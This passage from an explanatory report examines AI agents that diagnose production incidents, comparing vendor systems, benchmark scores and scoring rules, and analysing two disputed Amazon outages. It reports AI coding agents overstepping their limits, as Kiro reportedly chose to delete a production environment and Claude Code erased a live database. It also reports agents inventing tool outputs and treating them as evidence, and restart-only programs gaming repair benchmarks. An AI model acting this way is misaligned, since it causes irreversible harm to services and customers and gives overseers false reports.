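More data made this worse, because every extra tool call lengthened the prompt. Longer prompts gradually lowered the quality of the answers and could eventually exceed the model's input limit. Datadog's newer agent starts from a hypothesis, runs queries to test it, and checks whether the results connect that cause to the alert. The errors in the other service might still look serious, but they would not explain why commits had slowed. On the Kafka incident, the new version gave the correct cause.

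The newer version also keeps investigating after it finds a correct answer. In another incident, pods were crashing repeatedly, and the early agent correctly reported that one had run out of memory, but an engineer would still have had to find out why. The newer version breaks each supported hypothesis into narrower ones, and it traced the memory problem to a flood of unusually large messages. In Datadog's diagram of the investigation, the chain of causes continues to inefficient code for reading the messages.

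Such a search needs a stopping point. Shan and Ratchford write that the agent continues until it has no more hypotheses to explore. Zhao and colleagues' definition of a root cause gives a more practical limit because it depends on what an operator could have acted on. Under that definition, the agent could stop at the release in the payment incident.

An agent that tests hypotheses checks only the data relevant to them, a limitation that a broad summary doesn't have. If nobody has told it that releases can cause memory problems, and it doesn't generate that hypothesis itself, it may never query the deployment record. This is one reason to give an agent playbooks and past incidents, which suggest explanations it might otherwise miss.

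### Lessons from past incidents

Kiro's agent starts each investigation with material from earlier ones. When an engineer corrects the agent, the system stores the correction once and adds it to every later session. The agent also edits the document that led to the mistake. After a ticket closes, the system adds a summary of the investigation to the archive, which later sessions search first. For a new kind of incident, the agent drafts a playbook or an addition to an existing one. The step for checking individual cells was added to the rate-limit playbook this way, on the night of the incident.

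The step that saves lessons once failed because it accepted whatever text was waiting to be saved. When something interrupted a session, that text could be a raw comment from the ticket. An engineer's guess about one alarm, such as "probably just weekend traffic, ignoring for now", could then be stored as a lesson and go into every future session, including those about alarms that had nothing to do with weekend traffic.

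To fix this, the team made the system check that each lesson has the required structure before saving it, and added a nightly job that removes entries that should not be there. The structure check would stop a stray comment but not a false lesson that is properly formatted, so the team still depends on engineers to read what the agent has stored.

Closed tickets carry a similar risk. If an engineer restarted the payment service, saw latency recover and closed the ticket as "memory shortage, fixed by restart", the archive would contain a wrong diagnosis. In the next session, the assistant would find that ticket before looking at any telemetry, and the restart would appear to work again. The archive should therefore record how someone confirmed the cause, and ideally whether the alert came back.

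Microsoft's SuperDRI, which investigates incidents in cloud databases, relies even more on past incidents. (DRI, short for designated responsible individual, is Microsoft's term for an on-call engineer.) In *SuperDRI*, Zhu, Cahoon and colleagues turned more than 1,300 incident records from one year into a graph of over 10,000 nodes. Some nodes are problems, such as a query timeout, and others are actions, such as a diagnostic query or a restart. Links show that one problem causes another, that an action resolves a problem, or that one action leads to the next. During an incident, the agent retrieves the part of the graph that resembles the situation and chooses an action from it. If no action there fits, it searches a different part.

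Engineers can view and edit this graph, and the next investigation uses their changes. A bad link is therefore probably easier to find and remove than a bad sentence among hundreds of stored lessons. But the graph can only be as good as the tickets. If a team habitually restarted its database without finding the cause of the problem, the graph could record the restart as the resolution.

SuperDRI also sets permissions differently from Kiro. Its main investigating component runs read-only queries, and every tool call uses the existing permissions of the engineer who made the request. The agent can therefore reach more when a senior engineer uses it than when a new one does, whereas a fixed read-only account has the same limits whoever is on call.

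### Correlation, causes and practice

Anthropic's reliability engineers use Claude, the company's own model, during incidents. One of them, Alex Palcuie, assessed its performance at QCon London, a software conference, in March 2026. According to the summary of *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (Palcuie, 2026), the model is superhuman at observing logs and traces but still has difficulty distinguishing causation from correlation.

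Most of the successes in the talk involved finding something in a large amount of data. *Anthropic Uses Claude for Its Own Incident Response* reports that when a service began returning errors on New Year's Eve, Claude Opus 4.5 found an unhandled exception, an error the program had no code to deal with. A summary on daily.dev, a news aggregator for programmers, adds that Claude caught a case of fraud that people would have missed.

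The same summary includes a failure much like the payment incident. A language model's servers keep a KV cache, which stores intermediate results for text they have already processed. When this cache breaks, the servers have to repeat work, so they become busier even if customers send no more requests than usual. Claude saw overloaded servers and diagnosed a shortage of capacity. The broken cache had caused the overload, which was real and matched the timing of the incident. Adding servers would have relieved the overload for a while, which would have seemed to confirm the diagnosis.

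In the 2:33 AM alarm, Kiro's agent gave its engineer the same two possible explanations, a bug or a capacity problem. It avoided Claude's mistake by keeping both open, but this left the hardest part of the diagnosis to someone who had probably just woken up.

Read-only access makes causes harder to establish. The most reliable way to test a suspected cause is to change it and watch what happens, for instance by rolling back the payment release on one server and comparing its memory use with that of the others. An L2 agent can't do this, so it has to look for comparisons already in the data, such as the one between the two failing cells and the healthy ones. When every part of a service fails at once, there may be no such comparison, and an engineer would have to make a small change to test the cause.

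According to daily.dev, Palcuie also finds that Claude's post-incident reports, or postmortems, are readable but shallow and miss the root causes. A system that learns from closed tickets would repeat these shallow explanations in later investigations.

Assistants may also take away practice that engineers get from handling incidents. Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, argues that people develop a feel for how their systems fail by handling routine problems. If an agent handles those, engineers will have had less practice when they face an incident that it can't solve. Kalache, who worked on reliability at LinkedIn, presents this as a worry and gives no measurements. According to daily.dev, Palcuie is also concerned about fading skills.

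The Kiro team's engineers still correct the agent and review its playbooks, and this work must preserve some of their knowledge. But reviewing a finished investigation is different from conducting one, and they may sometimes have to work without the agent. Kiro's command-line tool normally sends its requests through the service the team looks after, so a complete outage could also disable the agent unless the team has given it another route. Anthropic has this problem too. QCon London's *Speaker* page for Palcuie describes the task as having to "fix Claude without Claude when it goes down".

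### Speed without an error rate

Somarouthu reports the number of investigations, their speed and the share of reads, but doesn't directly measure accuracy. The closest figure is a mention of hundreds of stored corrections against thousands of completed runs. That could mean about 2 corrections per 100 runs (200 in 9,000) or 45 per 100 (900 in 2,000). Even exact counts would not give the error rate, because one bad run can need several corrections and a wrong diagnosis that nobody notices gets none.

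Datadog has a good way to measure accuracy. Its engineers label real incidents with their causes, and the agent investigates each one using the telemetry saved at the time. A language model then scores the results, and Datadog has aligned its scoring with human judgments. Shan and Ratchford show the scores in a bar chart, where the current version does best, but give no error rate in the text. They write that the product cuts the time to resolve incidents "by up to 95%", a best-case figure that doesn't show the typical reduction.

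Speed comparisons have a similar problem. Grafana's *A tale of two incident responses* describes an incident that the company's engineers and its assistant investigated at the same time. The assistant found the root cause in eight minutes, 20 minutes faster than the engineers. The comparison is useful because both worked on the same problem, but it covers only one incident, and Grafana chose which one to publish.

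Zhu and colleagues come closest to publishing an error rate. They tested SuperDRI on 61 incidents that they had kept out of the graph. It reached a mitigation, a step meant to reduce the harm, in more than 90% of them, so it failed in at most six. On average, 2.39 of its actions per incident matched the experts'. But reaching a mitigation doesn't require finding the root cause. In the payment incident, a restart would count as a mitigation even though the faulty release would still be running.

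The accounts of Palcuie's talk describe individual successes and failures but give no totals. The New Year's Eve case also involved an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, so the talk can't show how often current models confuse a symptom with a cause.

The Kiro team could estimate the agent's error rate fairly quickly. If engineers recorded the confirmed cause of 250 incidents, about a month's worth, and found that the agent had been wrong in 25, the true error rate would probably lie between 7% and 14%.

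## OpenRCA, ORCA-bench and SREGym: how often the diagnosis is right

Confirming the causes of real incidents takes engineers' time, so researchers often test assistants on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of failures with known causes. They usually break a test system on purpose, for instance by filling a disk or blocking a connection, and check whether an assistant can identify the fault from its symptoms.

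Even when the cause is known, benchmark designers have to decide what counts as a right answer. Suppose three assistants investigate the payment incident. The first names the payment service but thinks a rush of customers overloaded it. The second lists the payment service, the database and the network as suspects. The third names the payment service, the memory problem and the time it began. A lenient test would pass all three, while a strict one would pass only the third. Published scores for assistants range from 11% to 100%, and differences in scoring rules account for much of that range.

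### OpenRCA: every field has to match

Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) contains 335 failures from three enterprise systems, with over 68 GB of logs, metrics and traces. The assistant gets half an hour of telemetry and a question in plain English about when the fault began, which component failed, the reason, or some combination of these. As Wang, Qin and colleagues explain in *EviRCA* (2026), the components and reasons come from fixed lists, and an answer scores zero unless every requested item is right. The bank's system has 14 possible components and 8 possible reasons, so a random guess at both has a 1 in 112 chance of being right.

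When Microsoft released OpenRCA in January 2025, the best-scoring model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correctly diagnosed 38 of the 335 failures (11.34%). It ran in RCA-Agent, a purpose-built program that plans an investigation and then writes and runs Python code to analyze the data.

Later results have beaten that score. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *From General Agents to RCA Experts*, reran RCA-Agent with the much newer GPT-5.5, and it scored 31.8%. GPT-5.5 scored 44.9% in Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, which has no special design for diagnosing outages. GLM-5.2, a model with freely available weights, scored 46.1% in Codex. Wang and colleagues reached 40.6% to 43.9% with a method in which ordinary code searches the telemetry for anomalies and the language model only has to judge them.

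These newer scores are not strictly comparable with the old one or with each other. Huang and colleagues tested on the most recent fifth of the cases and gave each system equal weight in the average. Judging from their scores, the telecom system had only 11 test cases, so one more correct answer there would have raised the average by three points.

A perfect score may also be impossible. Traversal's *OpenRCA Isn't Root Cause Analysis* describes a case from the bank in which the official cause is high processor load on a component called IG01. IG01's telemetry looks almost the same as that of its neighbor IG02, and IG01's response times improved during the incident. An engineer with only this data would have no good reason to choose IG01. Traversal is a vendor and picked its own examples, so they show that such cases exist but not how common they are.

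### The right service for the wrong reasons

In *OpenRCA 2.0*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a new set of 500 failures and recorded how each one spread. They had injected the faults themselves, so they knew where each one began and could trace its effects forward to the symptom. In the payment incident, that path would run from the payment service to checkout, where the retries began and the latency alert fired.

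They then scored 11 leading models in three ways. The percentages are averages over the models, and the counts are those percentages of the 500 cases.

| What the answer had to contain | Share of cases | Cases out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one service that really was a root cause | 76.0% | 380 |
| Such a service, connected to the symptom by a verified path | 61.5% | about 308 |
| Exactly the right set of root causes | 20.7% | about 104 |

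The model named the correct service in 380 cases, but in about 72 of them, nearly one in five, its reasoning did not connect that service to the symptom by a verified path.

The larger drop, to 104, has a different explanation. In the other 276 cases, the model named a real root cause but also missed one or named an unrelated service. The 76.0% figure favors an assistant that lists several suspects, since only one of them has to be right. An on-call engineer who gets three suspects still has most of the work to do. The figures are also averages over 11 models, and the best models may do much better.

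Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, looked at the reasoning more closely, in 5,000 investigations of another 500 injected failures. They scored the links in each reported path with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × (correct links) / (links reported + links in the true path)

If the true path runs from the payment service to checkout to the website, it has two links. An assistant that reports links from payment to checkout and from payment to the website gets one right and scores 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) = 0.5.

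When the researchers replaced Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one agent, the share of cases in which it found the faulty service rose from 79.2% to 90.0%. Among those correct cases, its score for links, which measures how well it worked out the failure's spread, rose only from 0.66 to 0.67.

The explanation matters most when somebody acts on the answer. If an assistant correctly identifies the payment service but wrongly blames a rush of customers, engineers who follow its explanation will add servers instead of rolling back the faulty release.

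Lu and colleagues also classified the mistakes in the same agent's failed investigations. In 54% of the failures with Sonnet and 68% with Qwen, the agent claimed that a fault had passed between two services without checking the calls between them. In 30% and 44% respectively, it treated an absence of signals as evidence of health.

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that was easy to misdiagnose because the faulty service logged no errors. A bad setting in an online shop had cut off the inventory service, so no requests reached it, while the cart service that depended on it produced many errors. One published agent followed a fixed procedure that did not include reading logs and blamed the cart service. A simpler agent, free to write its own queries, found 1,291 log lines about refused connections to inventory. It then checked inventory's traffic,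 saw that it had fallen from about 1,450 requests a minute to none, and correctly identified inventory as the faulty service.

The simpler approach also did better overall. With three mid-tier models, Bi and colleagues' three simple setups averaged 65% to 77% on 90 failures, against 16% to 53% for five published agents with more of their steps fixed in advance. Bi and colleagues suggest still offering agents written procedures, but as optional guidance. Kiro's playbooks are closer to this, because the agent chooses them for itself.

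Some wrong answers have no basis in the data. On ORCA-bench, a set of 1,079 on-call tasks, answers included invented causes in up to 40% of cases. That figure is the worst result, but even a much lower rate would be a problem for an engineer who has no time to check. The University of Waterloo's *LLM reasoning failures in cloud root cause analysis* describes one way an agent can end up with invented evidence, which is to write out what a tool would probably return and then treat that text as a real result. This and related failures were most pronounced in smaller models working as agents.

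Software can catch this mistake fairly easily, because it already keeps a record of every tool call and can reject a report that cites a query the agent never ran. A real query that doesn't support the conclusion is harder to catch, as when the model in TriFleetRCA cited the wrong evidence for the network policy.

### SREGym: diagnose the fault, then repair it

In the tests described so far, assistants only had to give an answer. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) put agents in a running Kubernetes system with 90 problems and required them to fix what they found. The agents could query metrics, logs and traces through MCP, as ARGUS does, but they could also run commands that changed the system.

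An agent first submits its diagnosis in plain English. A language model grades it with nine yes-or-no questions about the component, the details of the fault and the extent of the damage. The pass mark is seven out of nine, so an answer that gets one of these subjects entirely wrong fails. The grader agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 sampled answers.

The agent then attempts a repair, and software checks that the fault is gone and the service is healthy, not just that the alert has cleared. In ITBench, an older benchmark, a program that only restarted pods repeatedly could "solve" 8 of 18 repair problems by clearing the alert, as a restart would in the payment incident.

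The best overall result came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Claude Sonnet 4.6. It attempted each problem three times, which makes 270 runs. The published percentages work out to these counts:

| | Repair worked | Repair failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis right | 164 | 32 | 196 |
| Diagnosis wrong | 40 | 34 | 74 |
| Total | 204 | 66 | 270 |

The agent got both parts right in 164 runs, or 60.7%. About one in five of its successful repairs followed a wrong diagnosis. Clark and colleagues give two reasons. In some cases, an agent recognised a symptom and applied a standard fix without understanding the cause. In others, it noticed that the failure persisted, dropped its first explanation and tried again.

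Trying again is reasonable in a test system, but in production each failed attempt changes a service that customers are using. A team that judged its agent only by whether the service recovered would count all 40 of these runs as successes. The 32 runs in the top row show that a correct diagnosis did not guarantee a working repair.

Production systems are also full of harmless anomalies. When the researchers added some, such as a pod that crashes and recovers by itself, Claude Code's share of correct diagnoses fell from 72.6% to 62.6%, and that of Codex with GPT-5.4 from 70.0% to 59.3%. All the agents tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly. A few found evidence of the real fault but dismissed it because it was unrelated to the anomaly they were investigating.

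Thirteen of the problems involved kinds of failure missing from the older benchmarks, and the agents did much worse on these. In one, a disk intermittently failed to read data. Claude Code and another agent blamed the application's code in every run, and neither examined the disk.

Another kind of failure resembles the payment incident. The researchers set a service to give up on a request after 50 milliseconds and retry up to 30 times, put it under heavy load, and then briefly slowed the processors. The retries kept the system overloaded after the slowdown ended. In such failures, the agents reliably found the bad settings or other trigger in the application, but none identified both interacting parts.

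Thirteen problems are too few for fine comparisons. Claude Code completed 11 of 39 runs on these problems without the added distractions and 19 of 39 with them. Distractions are unlikely to help, so most of that difference is probably due to chance.

In October 2026, the software company Cognition announced that its Devin Oncall agent had reached 100% on SREGym. According to details below a chart in *Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the test was SREGym-Lite, a curated set of 17 faults, rather than the full set of 90. Cognition ran the test itself and scored 100% with each of two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. A competing agent, CloudThinker, also reached 100% with GPT-6 Astra.

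Seventeen faults, like the ten ARGUS tests, are too few to establish an error rate. An agent that fails on one fault in ten would still pass them all about 17% of the time. Rachleff and colleagues caution that production systems are harder, and that agents there still stop at the first plausible cause.

### From 11% to 100%

| Test | What counted as success | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA, 2025 | Every requested field | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.3% |
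| OpenRCA, 2026 | Every requested field | GPT-5.5 | 44.9% |
| OpenRCA 2.0 | Exact set of root causes | Average of 11 | 20.7% |
| OpenRCA 2.0 | At least one root cause | Average of 11 | 76.0% |
| Bi and colleagues' 90 cases | The first component named | GPT-6.1 Sol | 88.9% |
| SREGym, 90 problems | Diagnosis and repair | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.7% |
| SREGym-Lite, 17 faults | Diagnosis and repair | GPT-6 Astra | 100% |

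These results can all be true, and they differ partly because some come from newer models. On SREGym-Lite, the best published score was 45.1% for Claude Sonnet 5, 76.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for GPT-6 Astra, though the agents around the models also differed. All three models came out within a few months of each other. A company can therefore learn almost nothing from an early 2025 score about an assistant it might buy today.

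Scoring also explains part of the differences between results. The 88.9% in Bi and colleagues' test is the highest figure for a large set of failures, and each case cost about 26 cents and took under five minutes. But the model only had to name a component, without giving a reason, a time or a path, and 87 of the 90 cases had a single root cause. When a failure had two interacting causes, as in SREGym's retry storms, the agents tended to find one and stop.

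The faults also differ. According to *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025), the faulty service has the most prominent symptom in most cases in existing public datasets. A program can therefore do fairly well by picking the service with the worst symptoms. In Bi and colleagues' test, a simple statistical method that does roughly this, with no language model, was right 38.9% of the time. In the payment incident, this method could easily have picked checkout.

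Real incidents seem to be harder to diagnose, though the evidence is thin. Huang and colleagues tested general agents on anomalies that had occurred at a large cloud provider while engineers were making changes. On average, the agents' first answer was right 24% of the time, compared with 36% on two public benchmarks, but the models were not all the same. The provider's data contained 88 confirmed anomalies, and if the researchers held back a fifth of them for testing, as they did elsewhere, the test set had about 18.

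Most of the shortfall came from the agents not knowing the system. When they could use lessons from earlier incidents at the same company, the figure rose from 24% to 74%. Engineers new to a team have much the same problem, because some metrics are always noisy and they learn which ones only through experience.

Huang and colleagues also measured what happens when an agent learns without checks, which was the worry about Kiro's stored lessons. Their system keeps a proposed lesson only if it helps on the incidents it came from and doesn't make the agent worse on a separate set. In a long series of benchmark cases, agents with both tests ended at 83%, agents that learned nothing at 43%, and agents that skipped the test on the separate set at 33%. One bad lesson was to give more weight to network anomalies. It helped with the network faults that had prompted it, but the agent then began to blame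 the network for processor and memory faults it had previously diagnosed correctly.

### Evidence grades

A high score can come from a weak test, so Zhao and colleagues grade the evidence separately from the result, on a scale from E0 to E4.

| Grade | Type of test | Example | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0, concept | None | Oracle's reference design | Whether it works |
| E1, benchmark | Constructed data or injected faults | OpenRCA 2.0, SREGym, the ten ARGUS faults | How it handles failures that arise naturally |
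| E2, production replay | Past incidents, evaluated afterwards | SuperDRI's 61 incidents | How it does without hindsight |
| E3, deployment or user study | People use it at work | Kiro's agent | Whether incidents go any better |
| E4, controlled outcome | A planned comparison in production that measures recovery and harm | None of the systems described so far | Whether the result holds elsewhere |

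The grade applies only to the part of a product that somebody tested. Microsoft teams use RCACopilot's data collection in their work, but the researchers tested its language model on past incidents, so the evidence for its diagnoses is E2. By the same rule, Devin Oncall's perfect score is E1, no matter how many customers use the product.

A higher evidence grade doesn't mean that an agent is more accurate. Kiro's agent has E3 evidence and no published error rate, while the best agent in Bi and colleagues' test has an error rate of 11% and only E1 evidence. A company would want both a high evidence grade and a published error rate.

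E4 evidence is rare because it is expensive to collect. A company could collect some by attaching the assistant's report to a random half of its alerts, then comparing recovery times and the number of mistaken changes engineers made with and without the report. The company would need many incidents, because most are minor and the serious ones vary enormously. Zhao and colleagues examined 22 systems, of which only two could change anything in the infrastructure they operated, and neither had E4 evidence.

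### When the data do not decide

Sometimes the correct diagnosis is that nobody can tell yet. The bank failure with two nearly identical components is an example, but OpenRCA gives no credit for that answer. Bi and colleagues also score a missing answer as zero, the same as a wrong one, so under these rules a guess can raise the score but never lower it.

On call, a wrong answer has a cost. Suppose a right diagnosis is worth 1, a wrong one costs c, and saying "the data do not decide" is worth 0. If the assistant is right with probability p, answering is worthwhile only when

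p − (1 − p) × c > 0, or p > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong answer carries no penalty, as in most benchmarks, the assistant should always answer. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the assistant should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong rollback would do four times as much harm as a correct one would do good, that threshold rises to 80%.

Benchmarks rarely test how an assistant responds when the telemetry contains no evidence of the fault, partly because their designers remove such cases. Bi and colleagues screened 542 failures and dropped 56 because neither a language model nor an automatic check could find any evidence of the fault in the telemetry. That makes sense for ranking diagnostic methods, but an assistant in production will also receive alerts from failures like these. If it has been tested only on solvable cases, nobody knows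 what it will do with them.

Poor datasets only partly explain why some cases are unsolvable. In a sample of the most complex failures that Huang and colleagues' system got wrong, more than 75% could not be diagnosed by human operators either. A fairer benchmark would keep some unsolvable cases and give credit for recognising them. It would also have to penalise abstaining on solvable cases, or an assistant could avoid every error by never answering.

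An abstention is most useful if it includes a next step for the engineer. "Unknown" adds nothing to the alert. For the bank failure, a better answer would be that either component could be at fault, along with the measurement that would show which one is. Kiro's report at 2:33 AM came close to this, since it left two causes open and recommended a next step.

An assistant could use its own confidence to decide when to withhold a diagnosis, but only if that confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the diagnoses it gives with 80% confidence are right. The examples so far are not encouraging, since ARGUS and an early version of TriFleetRCA both reported high confidence in diagnoses that were incomplete or wrong.

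Running the same investigation several times is a way to check a diagnosis without relying on what the model writes about itself. Bi and colleagues ran each case three times with two OpenAI models. GPT-6 Luna, the weaker one, was right in some runs and wrong in others on 32% to 36% of cases, so whether a single answer from it is right depends partly on chance. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the figure was only 7% to 8%.

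Sol was wrong in 13% to 16% of its runs, and since so few cases varied between runs, more than half of those errors must come from cases it got wrong all three times. Agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right, especially with a strong model, though disagreement is still a good reason to call a person.

A company can check the calibration of its own assistant by recording the confidence stated for each diagnosis next to the cause that engineers later confirm. Out of 100 diagnoses at 80% confidence, between 72 and 88 should be right. If only 60 are, engineers should stop treating the stated confidence as a probability. The company has to start a new record when it changes the model, because the new model's confidence may be miscalibrated in a different way even if its diagnoses are more accurate.

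## Two Amazon outages: a wrong suggestion and an agent with too much access

In production, a wrong diagnosis does harm when the assistant makes a bad change itself or an engineer makes one on its advice. Amazon appears to have had one outage of each kind, in December 2025 and March 2026. Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about both, and most of the evidence comes from anonymous sources, leaked documents and company statements.

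### December 2025: Cost Explorer

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, rents computing services to other companies, which use its Cost Explorer tool to track their spending. In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer went down in one of the two AWS regions in mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February that the interruption lasted 13 hours and followed changes that engineers had let the coding tool Kiro carry out. Its sources were four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarizes the report, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", roughly the set of resources on which the service ran. (The Kiro team's alarm investigator runs on the same product, but no published account connects it with this outage.)

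The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave the tools that engineer's permissions. The engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which AWS normally required.

Amazon published a rebuttal on February 20 that blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, which in AWS is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. It called the interruption brief, without giving a duration, and said no customers had inquired about it. The company told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorization by default. AWS then made peer review mandatory for production access and added staff training.

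The newspaper's sources described another outage, involving a different Amazon coding assistant. Amazon said it was "entirely false" that a second event had affected AWS, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event took place elsewhere in Amazon. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes a senior AWS employee who called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

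### March 2026: an outdated wiki

In early March, Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week, according to the Financial Times. NDTV, relaying a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes two of the incidents. On March 2, customers saw incorrect delivery times at checkout, which led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. The documents reportedly named Amazon's AI tool Q as part of the trigger. On March 5, an outage led to 6.3 million lost orders after somebody deployed a production change without the formal documentation and approval process.

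*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a six-hour outage on Thursday, March 5, that locked shoppers out of checkout and their accounts. Amazon attributed it to an erroneous code deployment, according to Tom's Hardware.

In a second rebuttal, on March 11, Amazon said that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools. In that incident, it said, an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". It also said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code, and that its systems had let the error have a broader impact than it should have.

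Amazon did not say which incident this was. If only one incident involved AI and the internal documents are right about Q, the wiki advice was probably part of the March 2 incident. This is an inference, and no source links the advice to the six-hour outage.

The two sides also disagree about how much AI had to do with the wider pattern. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that a briefing note for an internal meeting cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" and incidents with a "high blast radius", meaning that one change could damage a lot at once. The Financial Times, which viewed both versions of the note, reported that someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting.

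Amazon then reportedly began a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical systems, with two reviewers for each change. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Both accounts could be accurate if the reset covered all changes to those systems, whether or not AI helped write them.

No public account of either outage describes an alert at the start. Both outages are still relevant to assistants that respond to alerts, because those assistants can also rely on an outdated page or have more permissions than they need.

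The tool in the wiki incident worked at L1 because it only gave advice. The incident shows that a low authority level does not limit the harm if the engineer who takes the advice has write access. Kiro's level in December is less clear. It was L3 if the engineer approved the deletion, but if Kiro acted without asking, it had the freedom of L4 without the safeguards that level requires.

### "User error, not AI"

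Amazon's defense of the December outage combines several claims, some stronger than others.

The strongest argument for calling this "user error" is that somebody had misconfigured the role. None of the published accounts disputes this, and Kiro could not have deleted the environment without permission to do so. But "user error" may be the wrong name for the mistake. The engineer who used Kiro may not have set up the role, and if the permissions were "broader than expected", somebody had failed to notice how broad they were.

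Amazon also says that the same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual action. Anyone with that role could have deleted the environment, but a person might have been less likely to do it. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no figures. A fair comparison would need the number of changes made with and without AI, and how many of each went wrong.

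Kiro asks for authorization by default, but users can change this setting, and Amazon has not said whether Kiro asked before the deletion in December. If it did, the engineer approved a bad plan. Otherwise, nobody reviewed the plan, and only in that case would turning the prompts back on fix the problem.

Amazon's weakest claim is that AI was involved by "coincidence". That would be true if the engineer had already decided to delete the environment and only used Kiro to enter the command. The newspaper's sources say Kiro chose to delete it, and Amazon's rebuttal does not address who made that decision.

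So there may well have been a user error, but that doesn't rule out an AI error. Under Zhao and colleagues' definition, the excess permission is a good candidate for the root cause because an operator could have removed it in advance. Google's definition allows several root causes, so Kiro's choice could be another.

The two problems can also combine, as they did in a smaller case. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, reports that the engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Claude Code. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation could not distinguish real resources from those that were safe to delete. It erased the live site, including a database with years of course data, which Grigorev later restored with help from AWS support. Grigorev blamed over-reliance on the agent, saying that letting it make and execute the changes from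 start to finish had removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion.

Amazon's account of the wiki incident is harder to defend. Amazon says the cause was "unrelated to AI" but also that the engineer followed inaccurate advice from an AI tool. An engineer who read the wiki directly might have made the same mistake, which is the best argument for Amazon. But a wiki page usually shows when somebody last edited it, and it may mention systems that an experienced engineer knows are gone. An AI tool's answer can leave out both of these warning signs. Amazon also says that the tool "inferred" the advice, so the wiki may never have contained it in that form.

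Quinn (2026) argues in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that a healthy engineering culture would accept that the tool contributed and explain what would change. Amazon did announce changes in both posts, and these are more useful than the argument over blame.

### Which safeguards would have helped

| Safeguard | Cost Explorer, December | Outdated wiki, March |
|---|---|---|
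| Least privilege | Very likely to stop it, if the role could not delete production resources | Unlikely, since the AI tool only gave advice and the engineer presumably needed the access |
| A second approver | Likely, if the request clearly showed the deletion | Possible, if the approver knew that the wiki was out of date |
| Dated documents with an owner | No known connection | Quite likely, if the tool had skipped the page or shown its date |
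| A limit on how far one change can spread | Would not stop the deletion, but might reduce the damage | Would not stop the error, but would reduce the damage |

Least privilege means giving a person or program only the permissions its task requires. It is hard to apply to engineers, who need broad permissions in an emergency. If an AI tool inherits those permissions, it also has them during routine work.

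AWS now offers a way to give an engineer and the engineer's agent different permissions. In RedMonk's *Inside the AWS Agent Toolkit with Liam Greenamyre* (2026), an AWS product manager explains that access rules can check pieces of information called context keys to distinguish a person's actions from an agent's. A company could let an engineer delete a production environment by hand but refuse the same request from the engineer's agent. Greenamyre also recommends separate development accounts, where an agent that deletes and recreates an environment would destroy only a test copy.

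An agent can still make mistakes when its permissions are well chosen. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, participants described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked to do. In the payment incident, an agent with permission to restart services might restart the payment service when the engineer had only asked for an explanation.

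A second approver helps only if nobody can skip the approval. Amazon already had a formal approval process before the March 5 outage, and somebody deployed the change without it. Amazon reportedly lost more than 50 times as many orders in that outage as in the one on March 2. The software that deploys changes therefore has to reject any change that hasn't been approved. Automated rule checks can do part of this work.

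For documents, the useful date is when somebody last confirmed the page was correct. The date of the last edit can mislead, because an engineer may have fixed a typo yesterday on a page that has been wrong for two years. The page's owner has to do the confirming. An AI tool could leave out pages that are overdue for a check, or show the date next to its advice. Checking every page on a schedule takes a lot of work, so it might be better to flag a page whenever somebody changes the system it describes.

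Engineers usually limit the spread of a change by applying it to a small part of the system first and waiting for problems to appear. If the March 2 error had reached only 5% of customers before somebody stopped it, Amazon might have lost about 6,000 orders instead of 120,000. This method works less well for faults that take time to appear, and the payment service's cache, for example, would have looked fine in a one-hour trial.

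It also gives little protection against a deletion within the trial area, which takes effect at once and may be hard to reverse. The Cost Explorer outage affected only one service in one region, but reportedly took 13 hours to fix.

### Analysts with wrong AI advice

In the wiki incident, the AI tool could affect production only through a human, as the L1 and L3 designs require, but the engineer followed its wrong advice. Researchers call this an error of commission. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that automation bias also produces errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reports that Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of studies from aviation, medicine and the military traced over-reliance to how people divide their attention. This is relevant to on-call engineers, who have little attention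 to spare during an incident.

A randomized trial at Microsoft gives the clearest numbers. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) studied an AI agent that sorts emails reported as phishing, meaning messages designed to trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files. The task resembles alert triage because analysts must quickly decide which reports are real threats, and most are not.

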